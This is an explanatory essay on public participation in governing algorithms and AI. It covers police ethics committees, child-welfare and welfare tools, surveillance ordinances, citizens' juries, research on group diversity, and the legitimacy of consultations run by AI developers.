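Oswald and colleagues interviewed 26 people for their evaluation: ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten representatives of community groups. They also read the committee's documents and looked at two of the lab's tools. Oswald had chaired the committee from the start, which is a serious conflict of interest. The commissioner's office and the researchers' professional contacts helped to find interviewees, which may have favoured people with a good opinion of the committee. However, the interviews were anonymous, and the evaluation contains much criticism. The panel's annual report cites the evaluation as praise without mentioning that the chair led it.

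Most interviewees thought the committee examined projects seriously. One police representative could not think of a recommendation that the police had ignored. Another complained that the lab's finished tools were going unused because staff were waiting for the committee's permission, which they did not need. If that is right, the committee has more power than its formal role gives it.

The committee may also influence projects that never reach a meeting. Lab staff said they sometimes warned colleagues who brought them an idea that they would not be willing to defend it in front of the committee. A count of recommendations that the police accepted would miss this effect.

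Oswald and colleagues found that no published document, including the minutes, systematically records whether the police followed the committee's advice on each project. One committee member said they had the impression that the committee was making a difference but could not see it. Projects had no fixed date for returning to the committee once officers were using them, so members rarely learned whether a tool had targeted the wrong people.

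Part of the problem is that the lab staff who build a tool don't use it, so they can explain a model's error rate but may not know whether a high score will lead to a visit from a social worker or an arrest. In March 2024 the chair asked whether a senior police representative would attend future meetings, according to the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024* (2024). Some police interviewees, however, thought members strayed too far into operational matters. During a discussion of a model involving drones, for example, members questioned whether the police should use drones at all.

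The evaluation found the weakest results on public involvement. None of the ten community representatives had taken part in the committee's work, and most did not know it existed. They were more familiar with the panels that review stop-and-search videos, where they could see what their time achieved. One said they would be surprised if the researchers had met anybody who had read the committee's minutes.

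The panel's published papers help people who know to look for them. When someone made a freedom of information request to West Midlands Police about its AI projects in 2025, the force referred them to the papers and said it had four machine learning models in use.

Critics told Kayser-Bril that the arrangement depends on goodwill. Griff Ferris of Fair Trials, a legal charity, expected the committee's influence to disappear if it came into real conflict with the police. The fate of the violence model is only weak evidence against this, because its technical problems gave the police their own reasons to stop. Campaigners at the French group La Quadrature du Net worried instead that advisory committees make it easier for governments to underfund proper regulators. One of them compared the committee to Meta's Oversight Board, although that board can at least order the company to remove a post.

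### Missing families in Allegheny County

The West Midlands minutes at least show what outsiders objected to. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, official documents describe years of consultation but do not mention an objection that affected families have raised.

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families when someone calls its hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. Staff consider the score when they decide whether to investigate. The county says community engagement was a priority and cites six meetings about the project, including three early ones to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders".

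*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026) examines who these stakeholders were. An evaluation of the project lists county staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. Pandey and Saxena found no document that shows the families whose records feed the tool as participants. At community meetings, people discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters assured them it used only data the county already had.

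That answer does not address a more basic objection that other researchers heard while working with affected families. Poor families use more public services, so the county has more data about them, and the affected families felt that the tool treated poverty as a sign of bad parenting. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that discusses this objection, even to reject it. An ethics review for the county focused on whether the tool was more accurate than the alternatives.

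Pandey and Saxena call this pattern the "legibility trap". Officials have to show that they consulted people, so they record what fits easily into a report, such as the number of meetings or a preference about data sharing. A demand not to build the tool has no obvious place there. Pandey and Saxena think this happens even when officials act in good faith, and that a legal duty to consult may not prevent it.

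The theory is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Pandey and Saxena analysed 22 documents from three places, and the eight from Allegheny all came from the county or from people working for it. The documents show what officials wrote down, but not everything people said at the meetings. Some families may also have supported the tool.

Frontline staff may have protected families more than the meetings did. Pandey and Saxena cite a study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate at which the county investigated cases. Workers reduced this to 9% by looking at each case as a whole and allowing for the tool's weaknesses. They could do this because they were allowed to disagree with the score.

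### Oakland's review before purchase

Some US cities have laws requiring a public review before the police or other departments buy surveillance technology. By 2021, 25 places had passed such laws. Oakland, California, has one of the strongest.

Oakland created its Privacy Advisory Commission in January 2016, after residents campaigned against a planned surveillance centre. Under a later ordinance, a city department that wants new surveillance technology must first take its proposal to the commission. The city council must consider the commission's recommendation, and can approve the purchase only if it finds that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil rights will be protected.

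The commission cannot veto a purchase because the council makes the final decision, but it hears about the technology before the city pays for it. West Midlands Police, by contrast, can choose not to consult its panel.

Detroit had no such law when its police department signed a contract for face recognition software in 2017 without asking the public or the council. By 2020 a coalition of civil rights groups was opposing the technology at council hearings. Tawana Petty, one of the organisers, told the council that the city was using racially biased technology on its Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The council renewed the contract anyway. In 2021 it passed an ordinance that requires a hearing and a vote before the city adopts new surveillance technology, but the police can skip both in "exigent circumstances", which they define themselves. Oakland's law also has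 an emergency exception, which the law's own supporters saw as a way for officials to evade the rules.

Oakland's commission, which consists of nine volunteers with no full-time staff, has also struggled to get the information it needs. In 2021 the campaign group Secure Justice sued, arguing that the police and the city attorney's office had broken the ordinance by failing to provide documents the commission had requested. Outsiders can sue in Oakland because the ordinance creates a legal duty, which the West Midlands panel lacks, but suing is a slow way to obtain documents.

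None of this shows how often the commission changes a decision. To find out, someone would have to go through its recommendations and count how many purchases the council approved as proposed, approved with new conditions, or refused. It would also help to know how many proposals departments withdrew or never made because they expected a difficult hearing.

### Mapping a welfare algorithm in the Netherlands

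Outsiders may also find problems in a system that a city already uses. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) tested this in an unnamed Dutch city. Like many Dutch public bodies, the city publishes a register of its algorithms. The researchers chose one entry, Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether someone qualifies. Unlike the models in the West Midlands, Avola does not learn from data.

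Eight people took part in the study: four city employees, two staff members from the municipal ombudsman, which handles complaints against the city, and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them joined the mapping workshops. The researchers gave each person a large printed diagram, based mainly on the register's information about Avola, and asked them to add anything missing. City employees worked in one workshop and the others in a separate one, so the two groups did not discuss the system with each other. The researchers then combined the six maps.

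People's additions to the map depended on their jobs. City employees filled in the chain of political responsibility, from the officials who commissioned Avola up to the national parliament. Civil society staff added ways to complain that the register had left out, such as the data protection authority and the courts. They also asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments and whether the assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them remarked that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map.

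The researchers used the combined map for a safety analysis, a method engineers developed for industries such as aviation. Analysts start with a loss they want to prevent, such as refusing benefits to someone entitled to them. They then work out who controls each part of the system, what information those people receive, and how a wrong or missing action could lead to the loss.

In one possible case, a record is out of date, so Avola applies the rules correctly to the wrong facts and advises the caseworker to refuse the application. The caseworker trusts the program because it "just" applies the law, and may also be short of time or reluctant to justify a different decision to a supervisor. The applicant complains, and the city corrects that one case. But if nobody compares complaints, the city never notices that the same error is affecting other people and never asks the supplier to fix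 it.

The city's own documents suggest that this concern is realistic. In the register, the city says only that it has assessed the program's effects on fundamental rights. The researchers obtained the assessment. Under a question about how the city measured errors, someone had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Without a number, neither the ombudsman nor a court can check whether that is true.

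The study shows that people outside the city government can notice gaps that the register hides, but not that Avola has wrongly refused anyone. The analysis relied on ombudsman and civil society staff to speak for benefit claimants, none of whom took part. Claimants might have known which records are most often out of date. The exercise will help them only if the city acts on it, perhaps by starting to count errors and publishing the results.

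### How a citizens' jury works

The members of all these bodies are mostly specialists, officials or people who already care about the subject. A citizens' jury is meant to show what a wider public would think if it had time to learn about an issue. The organisers set a question and recruit perhaps 12 to 25 people, usually by selecting a roughly representative group from volunteers. Jurors are paid for their time. Over several days they question expert witnesses with different views, discuss the evidence in small groups with a facilitator, and vote or write recommendations.

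The method is similar to the one Meta used in its deliberative forums, but a jury is much smaller and usually spends longer on one question. The small size allows detailed discussion but makes a vote of 11 to 7 poor evidence of what the country thinks. Organisers can also influence the result through the question, the choice of witnesses and the options on the ballot.

Researchers in Manchester held two juries in 2016 on how far patients should control the use of their health records for research. Each had 17 members and lasted three days. By the end, 33 of the 34 jurors supported using the records for research. Of these, 24 wanted patients to be able to opt out, 6 wanted researchers to ask for permission first, and 3 would have allowed access without any consent process. Half the jurors became more willing to share data over the three days, and only two became less willing.

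England introduced a national opt-out for health data in 2018, which is close to what most of the jurors wanted. But the National Data Guardian, an official adviser on health data, had recommended an opt-out in a separate review in 2016, so the government could easily have adopted the same policy without the juries.

A case from 2019 shows a clearer link between a jury and a decision. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was preparing guidance on how organisations should explain decisions made with AI. It held two five-day juries of 18 people each with health researchers in Manchester. Jurors had to choose between more accurate systems and systems that could better explain their decisions for four uses: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and deciding which offenders should get help to avoid a criminal record.

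Jurors preferred accuracy to explanation for the two medical uses. They thought an explanation mattered at least as much as accuracy for jobs and criminal justice, partly because it can help people to spot bias or do better next time. The regulator reported this result while it was still writing the guidance. The final version, published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020, tells organisations to consider the context when they decide what to explain. The juries therefore plausibly influenced the guidance, although experts might have given the same advice. Finding out whether job applicants later received better explanations would require looking at what employers did.

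The juries were probably more useful because the regulator had a document to write and a reason to want their answer. The Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* summarises a campaign report that proposes making such connections between public deliberation and decision-making routine through "docking points", where the leaders of international AI negotiations would commit to hearing and considering what citizens' assemblies recommend. According to the report, participation can break political deadlock and make it harder for companies to capture the process. These are large claims, and leaders could consider the recommendations and still reject them.

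### The EU's advisory forum

Article 67 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for a multi-stakeholder advisory forum. The forum's job is to give technical expertise and advice to the European Commission and the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

The Commission appoints the members from people and organisations with recognised expertise in AI. They must include industry, start-ups, smaller businesses, civil society and academia, with a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Members serve for two years, which the Commission can extend to up to four. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity have permanent seats, as do the three European organisations that write technical standards.

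Unlike a citizens' jury, the forum has no members chosen by lot, and an ordinary person affected by an AI system would need an organisation to speak for them. The forum has a firmer legal footing than the West Midlands panel, which a future commissioner could abolish, but its powers are just as limited. It can prepare opinions and recommendations when the Board or the Commission asks for them. It must meet at least twice a year and publish an annual report, but Article 67 does not oblige the Commission to follow its advice or give reasons for rejecting it.

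## Does a diverse committee decide better than a uniform one?

A diverse committee sometimes decides better than a uniform one, but across hundreds of studies of workplace teams, the average advantage is close to zero. The clearest experimental benefit comes from mock juries, whose task differs in important ways from an AI committee's.

Better judgement is only one reason to want a diverse committee. People affected by a system may deserve a say in decisions about it even if their votes never change the result, and the public may trust a committee more if it includes people like them. Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, notes that the United States requires representative juries mainly to protect the rights of defendants and jurors and to keep the courts legitimate in the public's eyes, though more accurate verdicts may be a further benefit.

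Different reasons for wanting a diverse committee can call for different members. To improve accuracy, organisers need people who know different things. To represent everyone, they may have to reserve seats for small groups. If they chose 12 members by lot, a group that makes up 5% of the population would have no member 54% of the time. Trust depends on people knowing that the committee exists, and most of the community representatives interviewed in the West Midlands did not know about the one there. A company might also win trust it doesn't deserve by appointing a varied committee and ignoring it.

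### How different errors cancel out

The mathematical case for diversity starts with numerical estimates. If a group takes the average of its members' estimates, then, as Page, a University of Michigan researcher, puts it in a set of slides, crowd error equals average error minus diversity. Written out in full:

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

Here θ is the true value, sᵢ is the estimate of member i, and c is the average of the estimates. The last term is the variance, which measures how widely the estimates are spread around c.

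Suppose two committees estimate how many people a benefits tool will wrongly refuse next month, and the true number is 10.

| Estimates | Average estimate | Members' average squared error | Variance | Committee's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 8, 16 | 10 | 18.67 | 18.67 | 0 |
| 12, 13, 14 | 13 | 9.67 | 0.67 | 9 |

The committee members who guessed 12, 13 and 14 are individually more accurate, missing by 3 on average, while members of the other committee miss by 4. But they all guess too high, so the average of their guesses also misses by 3. The other committee's high and low guesses cancel out exactly, so its average is correct.

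The equation is always true, but more diversity doesn't necessarily mean less error. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that changing the estimates usually changes both terms on the right. A newcomer helps only if their errors offset those of the others. If a committee estimates a true value of 10 as 9, 10 and 11, replacing the third member with someone who guesses 20 raises the variance from 0.67 to 24.67, but it also moves the average from exactly right to 3 too high.

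Another formula in Page's slides gives the error to expect from a group of n people:

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n + covariance × (n − 1)/n

In this formula, variance is how much each person's estimate tends to fluctuate, and covariance is how much different people's estimates fluctuate together. As a committee grows, the variance term shrinks towards zero, but the bias and most of the covariance remain. Twenty people who have all read the same misleading report will probably make much the same mistake as five.

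### Hong and Page's theorem

Hong and Page (2004) made the bolder claim, in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, that a random group can beat a group of the best individuals. Their problem solvers were simple search procedures in a computer simulation, which assigned random values between 0 and 100 to 2,000 points on a circle. Each solver checked three fixed distances ahead, such as 1, 4 and 11 places, and moved whenever it found a higher value. When it got stuck, the next solver took over from that point, and the search ended when none of them could find a higher value.

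With distances of up to 12 places, the ten best solvers reached an average value of 92.6, and ten random ones reached 94.5. With distances of up to 20, the averages were 93.5 and 96.1. The best solvers tended to use similar steps, and Hong and Page attributed their worse performance as a group to this similarity.

Their theorem assumes that:

- a solver never makes a solution worse
- no solver always finds the best solution
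- whenever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it
- one solver has the highest average score.

Given these assumptions, N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better than the best N₁ out of N randomly drawn solvers, for some N₁ and some larger N.

An example from Romaniega shows why. Take four solutions, ranked from worst to best as a, b, c and d. Solver 1 can get from a to b and from c to d, solver 2 can get only from b to c, and solver 3 only from a to b. Solver 1 does best on average, but if it starts at a, it gets stuck at b, and so would a hundred copies of it. Solvers 1 and 2 together can go from a to b, then c, then d.

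The best-known objection to the theorem concerns these copies. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem has almost no content once its technical language is removed. For example, suppose each face of a die stands for a different solver. Fifty throws pick a random group, which will almost certainly include all six solvers and therefore always find the best solution. The "best" group is the top fifty from 10,000 throws, which will almost certainly be fifty copies of the same solver. Six different solvers unsurprisingly beat fifty copies of one, and no employer chooses between groups like these.

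Thompson also found that the theorem is false as stated, because it needs a further assumption that no two solutions have equal value. When Thompson reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, those groups did worse than the typical random group. The solvers in the original simulation also differed little in ability, so passing over the best ones sacrificed little. In the run that Hong and Page describe in detail, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

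People who get stuck in different places can still help one another, as long as they recognise a better answer when they see it. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which replicated Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models do not reliably show when.

The condition that members recognise a better answer is hard for a committee to meet. Romaniega notes that the theorem requires every solver to rank the solutions in the same way, whereas people in politics disagree about values. If a change to a police model catches more future offenders but flags more innocent people, some members will call it an improvement and others a step backwards. Romaniega also proves a theorem in which the abler group beats the diverse one. It assumes that one member of the diverse group makes one solution worse, and that a group stops searching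 if two members keep reversing each other's changes. Which group wins depends on the assumptions, so answering the question requires evidence from real groups.

### Racially mixed mock juries

Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them during jury duty, and formed 29 mock juries of six. Fourteen were all White, and fifteen had four White members and two Black members. Everyone watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. The juries then had up to an hour to reach a unanimous verdict.

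| Average per jury | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts raised, out of 46 | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Factual errors | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Errors that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

White jurors accounted for most of the extra facts raised in mixed juries. On average, each raised 5.3 new facts in a mixed jury and 4.3 in an all-White one, and they made fewer errors in mixed juries. In private votes taken before the discussion, 34% of White jurors in mixed juries thought the defendant guilty, compared with 51% of those in all-White juries and 23% of Black jurors.

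Sommers suspects that sitting in a mixed group made White jurors more careful to avoid prejudice, but did not test this directly. A questionnaire about racism, which half the juries filled in before the trial, also lowered the share of guilty votes from 47% to 34%, but it had no reliable effect on what jurors said in the discussion.

The experiment measured how well the juries discussed the case, not whether they reached the right verdict. Only one jury convicted, 16 acquitted and 12 failed to agree, so Sommers could not usefully compare verdicts. Even a difference in leniency would not have shown which juries were more accurate. The people who counted facts and errors could see each jury's racial make-up, though they did not know what Sommers expected to find. The defendant was Black, so White jurors may have had more reason to be careful than they would in, for example, a contract dispute.

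### Biased programmers or biased data?

In *Biased Programmers?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested whether the people who build a model matter as much as the data they are given. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers write programs to predict people's mathematics scores from details on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university training course, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew.

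The researchers randomly divided the engineers into four groups. One received representative training data. The other three received data that mostly fitted common expectations about who is good at mathematics. *Biased programmers or biased data* (2020), a short summary of the experiment, calls this a "dataset of convenience". Of these three, one got no further help, one got a reminder that algorithms can be biased, and one got the reminder plus a plain-language guide to correcting for unrepresentative samples.

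The data caused most of the bias. Better data also made engineers work longer and respond more to rewards for good performance. These two effects accounted for a third of the benefit of better data. The reminder made predictions more accurate by reducing random error, but did not reduce bias. The guide helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased programs. But two men's programs tended to make the same errors (the covariance in Page's formula), so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's gave better results than averaging two men's.

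The comparison between datasets is strong because the researchers assigned the data at random. They could not assign gender or race, so engineers of different genders or races may also have differed in other ways, such as training. Only 29% were women and about 5% were Black or Latino, too few for firm conclusions about the smaller groups. The experiment also dates from an earlier period of AI. Each engineer built a small model from a table of data, so the results may not apply to the large teams that develop language models. The engineers also did not deliberate with each other. The researchers combined their predictions afterwards, which a committee deciding whether to allow a product cannot do.

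### Hundreds of studies of workplace teams

In *Making the Difference*, Page argues that organisations with diverse employees often perform best. Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) tested such claims in *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* by combining 2,638 results from 615 reports, published in several languages between 1961 and 2023. They measured the link as a correlation, which is 0 if diversity and performance are unrelated and 1 if they rise together perfectly. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams performs better, assuming both measures follow a bell curve.

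| Type of diversity | Examples | Correlation with performance | Chance that the more diverse team does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age, ethnicity | 0.014 | 50.4% |
| Cognitive | Education, personality, values | 0.020 | 50.6% |
| Job-related | Role, time in the organisation | 0.042 | 51.3% |

Results varied widely around these averages, with diversity linked to clearly better performance in some settings and clearly worse in others. The link was somewhat stronger, though still weak, for creative work and for research and development teams. Studies that found demographic diversity harmful seem less likely to have been published, so even 0.014 may be too high.

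Nearly half the studies were about management teams, and only 9% of the results on demographic diversity dealt with race or ethnicity. Few of these teams resemble a panel that includes benefit claimants. A correlation among existing teams also can't show what would happen if a company changed who sat on its committee.

In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues combined 406 results from 38,304 teams. They found that members of demographically diverse teams were more likely to divide into "us" and "them", and they found no support for the idea that such teams make fuller use of their members' information. The mixed mock juries, by contrast, discussed more facts than the uniform ones. However, those jurors were strangers with one hour to discuss one case, and race was an obvious issue in it.

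### From juries and work teams to AI committees

Mock jurors heard witnesses for both sides, but an AI committee often hears mainly from the team that wants to use the system. When it does, its members are likely to err in the same direction. Any member who accepted the inflated precision figure that the police first gave the West Midlands committee would have thought the system better than it was, whatever their background. An independent test or access to the code would have done more to correct that mistake than a wider mix of members.

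A real jury's verdict also takes effect, whereas a company can ignore its board's advice on policy, however good the discussion was. Lack of power may also affect what members say. Wallrich and colleagues found that diversity had a less favourable link with performance in countries where people accept large differences in power. They compared countries, but a community member on a committee may likewise hesitate to contradict a police chief or the executive who appointed them. Even when members speak up, arguing doesn't reliably help. Yuan, Yin and Sun (2026) found in *The paradox of team conflict revisited* that the relationship between conflict and team performance varies substantially between settings.

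A demographically varied committee does not necessarily hold varied views. Hong and Page distinguish identity diversity, such as differences in ethnicity or training, from functional diversity, or differences in how people approach a problem. They also warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict and less trust. Members of the same demographic group can disagree, as the women who rated chatbot answers did. A company could also fill nine seats with people from nine countries who might think alike because they all studied law and worked in technology policy. Appointing someone who has filled in the benefit form and been refused might do more to uncover problems that the others would miss.

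Sommers's jury experiment suggests that demographic diversity can be useful even when minority members contribute no unusual facts, because it may make the other members prepare more carefully. Sommers put two Black jurors on each mixed jury because earlier research suggested that a lone minority member is more likely to stay quiet and give in to the majority. That research is a reason to be wary of giving an affected group only one seat, although Sommers's experiment did not compare one seat with two.

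None of these studies compared AI oversight bodies with different memberships. A direct test could randomly assign people to mixed and uniform panels, give every panel the same file on an AI tool with known faults hidden in it, and count the faults each panel found. Half the panels could have the right to demand further documents, which would show whether access to information matters more than membership.

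## Is participation legitimate when the developer runs it?

Public input can make a developer's rules fairer and better informed, but it does not give the developer a right to set rules for everyone. The developer could have that right only if people outside the company had some control over how it consults them and what it does with their answers. Companies have rarely offered control over either.

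### Why people should have a say in rules that affect them

The usual argument starts from disagreement about values. Gabriel (2020) points out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that reasonable people hold conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even if someone discovered the true moral theory, evidence and reason probably wouldn't convince everyone else. Building that theory into a powerful AI system would impose it on people who reject it.

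Gabriel suggests looking instead for principles that people could accept as free and equal citizens while keeping their own beliefs. One person may support a right to protection from violence because they believe life is sacred, and another because such rights have a good record of reducing harm. The philosopher John Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. When people can't agree on a result, they may still agree on a fair way to reach one. Someone who loses a vote can accept the outcome because their vote counted as much as anyone else's. Similarly, a chatbot rule that was chosen fairly could be legitimate even for people who dislike it.

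An unwelcome rule matters less if people can avoid it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. Its owner can use another assistant or go to a shop, so nobody has forced them to do anything. If everyone had to shop through that one assistant, the people who wrote its rules would control what others eat and would owe them a justification. Keeping several differently designed systems on the market could therefore protect people without consulting them. But competition gives little protection if rival systems share the same values, and the 21 models that Meta's researchers tested mostly leaned toward the same ones in English.

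Some supporters also expect a large public to choose better than a few experts. They rely on Condorcet's jury theorem, which concerns voters choosing between a right and a wrong answer. If each voter independently has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time. If each voter has only a 45% chance, the larger group is almost always wrong. Steingrüber and Baum note that real voters influence one another and that the theorem could apply to a panel of experts too. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, but a main reason for asking the public is that nobody can show which values are correct.

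Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, argue that being heard matters even if it does not improve the result, because listening to people treats them as equals. They cite studies in which people were more satisfied with a decision when they thought the process was fair, whether or not it went their way. In one experiment, an algorithm that divided goods among a group did not seem fairer when people were told how it worked, but it did when the group could discuss and change the division, although 80% of groups changed nothing. People may have valued the discussion, or they may have found that they couldn't improve on the algorithm's division.

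### Input that a company can ignore

If people accept decisions more readily after a hearing, a company can gain approval by holding one and then doing what it had already planned. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this danger "participation-washing". For example, some cities require workshops before they approve a building project, but the experts who run them can listen to residents and then ignore what they said. Sloane and colleagues also count unnoticed labour as participation. Someone who selects the traffic lights in a reCAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block bots, may be labelling data for an AI company without pay or meaningful consent.

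*Power to the People?* describes a much older example from colonial Africa, where British administrators in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs and used the chiefs' authority to make colonial rule look legitimate. It warns that consultations run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics. Six of its seven authors worked at Google or DeepMind, so this criticism comes largely from inside the industry.

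The best defence of developer-run participation is that advice can change decisions. Anthropic added a principle on disability rights to its constitution after consulting the public, and West Midlands Police removed disputed stop-and-search data from a model. Participants aren't guaranteed the result they prefer, but neither are voters in an election. Whether an exercise misleads people depends on what the company claims about it. A company can honestly report that it asked 1,000 people, adopted one of their preferences and rejected two others for stated reasons. It would mislead people if it announced that the public wrote its rules, because the public never consented to them.

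This reply justifies consultation as a way to learn, but not as a source of authority. Someone who objects to a rule can fairly answer that the people consulted had no power to stop it. Participation without that power ranks as consultation or placation on Arnstein's ladder, however carefully the company listened.

### Who chooses the question, the people and the count

Whoever designs a consultation can influence its result without ignoring any answers. In the experiment on public rules, Anthropic's researchers decided who could take part and how much agreement a rule needed. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues point out in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (2024) that this procedure dropped controversial statements, such as those about whether a model should put the individual or the collective good first. A model will still face such questions, and without a public rule its behaviour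 depends on the rest of the training the company gives it.

The counting method matters too. In an invented example, 100 people rank three ways for a chatbot to respond when a user asks how to vote:

- 40 people want it to refuse, and would rather it compared the parties' policies than recommended a party
- 35 want it to recommend a party that fits the user's views, and would rather it compared policies than refused
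- 25 want it to compare policies, and would rather it recommended a party than refused.

| Counting method | Winner |
|---|---|
| Most first choices | Refuse, with 40 |
| Drop the option with the fewest first choices and count again | Recommend a party, by 60 to 40 |
| Put the options against each other in pairs | Compare policies, by 60 to 40 over refusing and 65 to 35 over recommending |

Each method is reasonable, but each produces a different rule from the same rankings. A company that sees the rankings before choosing a method can pick the one that produces the rule it wants.

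Every democratic procedure starts with rules that somebody had to choose. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because a vote can't justify its result unless something else justifies the voting rules. National elections have the same problem, so it isn't a reason to reject only company-run consultations. The particular worry about a developer is that it profits more from some answers than from others.

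A developer can reduce this worry by publishing the question, sample and counting method before anyone responds, and the anonymised answers afterwards. Anthropic published its votes and code, so others could at least recount them. Having someone else run the exercise would be better still. In 2023 the campaign group Connected by Data recruited 11 randomly selected members of the British public for a People's Panel on AI, which met alongside the government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and proposed actions for industry, academia and government. No AI company chose the panel's question or had to respond to its proposals. To have influence as well as independence, an outside organiser would need the company to commit in advance to carrying out the recommendations or explaining publicly why it would not.

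### Why companies have done so little

For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) interviewed nine people who worked at AI companies and three outside specialists between September 2022 and January 2023. The company staff generally thought participation could help make AI good for society, but they described scattered projects that gave participants no power to make decisions and had little lasting effect on the companies.

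The interviewees' reasons were that participation took money and staff time, and that no one part of a company was responsible for it. Staff also worried about exploiting participants, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. It was also hard to know whom to ask about a general-purpose product, because nobody could predict where people would use it. The sample was small, and Groves and colleagues recruited some interviewees who were already known for their interest in the subject, so conditions at other companies may have been worse.

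Since those interviews, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each consulted a thousand or more people, so the practical obstacles could be overcome. Consulting people does not remove the obstacles that concern power. Suresh and colleagues argue that companies exist mainly to protect their shareholders' interests, and that those with no legal liability for how customers use their products have less reason to work with the people at risk. Meeting with an advocacy group also exposes a company to public criticism.

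More recent evidence is less systematic but similar. *The Participatory Turn* (Davies and Tennison, 2025) reports on a symposium that drew more than 120 submissions and took place before that year's AI summit in Paris. Participants questioned whether Meta's governance team could turn its large public forums into meaningful change, and discussed how hard it was to find people inside companies who would champion such projects. Davies and Tennison, who both work for Connected by Data, think a tiny fraction of AI development budgets would pay for large-scale public input. If they are right, companies' reluctance to share control is a bigger obstacle than cost.

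### One model for everybody

Even a willing developer would struggle to involve everyone affected by a model that hundreds of millions of people use for different purposes. Suresh and colleagues argue that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much communities can directly shape such a model. Participation works best when people know the setting. A teacher can say a great deal about the risks of using a particular tutoring program in their classroom, but has much less to go on when asked whether a model should value respect more than clear intentions.

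Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation closer to where people use the system. They describe three layers. The "foundation" is the general model. The "subfloor" above it is a set of shared data, tests and rules for one field, such as medicine, and charities, unions or local governments could own it. The "surface" is a single product in a single place.

One hypothetical case is a tool that listens to medical appointments and writes the notes. Patient groups from different communities would pool recordings of their dialects and accents to adapt a shared speech recogniser, and would decide which risks to test for. For example, a group from a mostly Black community might ask midwives how mistakes in the notes could harm Black mothers. Each clinic's patients and staff would then decide whether to use the tool, and patients could opt out. A small clinic could rely on the shared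 tests instead of collecting its own data for every dialect.

The layers also let people bargain with the developer. A writer who objects to an AI company training on their work is unlikely to change the company's practice alone, but a journalists' union could negotiate a licence for all its members.

This is a good answer for decisions that people can make locally, but not for those that only the developer can make, such as what to train the general model on or whether to release it. An adapted model also inherits flaws from the general model. Suresh and colleagues want developers to respond to demands from the upper layers, but developers can refuse unless a contract or law requires them to respond.

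AI could also help very large groups deliberate, for example by summarising what thousands of people say. According to *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), parts of this approach work in carefully designed settings but not yet reliably in general use. The technology can also flatten differences between people's views. If a developer used its own model to summarise criticism of its rules, it would be making another choice that participants could not easily check.

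### Leaving the decision to elected governments

Some critics think that AI needs less of this kind of participation, not more. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, makes five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI:

- it doesn't answer a real need for legitimacy
- it duplicates institutions that already exist
- it uses up resources, which creates injustices of its own
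- it can overlook moral problems that the participants do not see
- it is the wrong remedy for the injustices that worry its supporters.

Someone with spare time can attend five workshops more easily than someone with two jobs, so adding meetings may give more influence to people who already have plenty of it. Himmelreich would rather make the public agencies that carry out and enforce decisions more democratic.

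This is persuasive for the largest decisions. Citizens can vote out a government that allows too much risk, but they can't remove a company's executives. *Power to the People?* likewise reserves matters such as law enforcement for democratic institutions, where people have rights and officials must answer to them. *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, which introduces a paper co-written by Hahrie Han, criticises many people in AI for seeming to want democracy without the politics. People who lose an argument in politics can organise, join a party and try again, which participants in a company's survey usually can't do.

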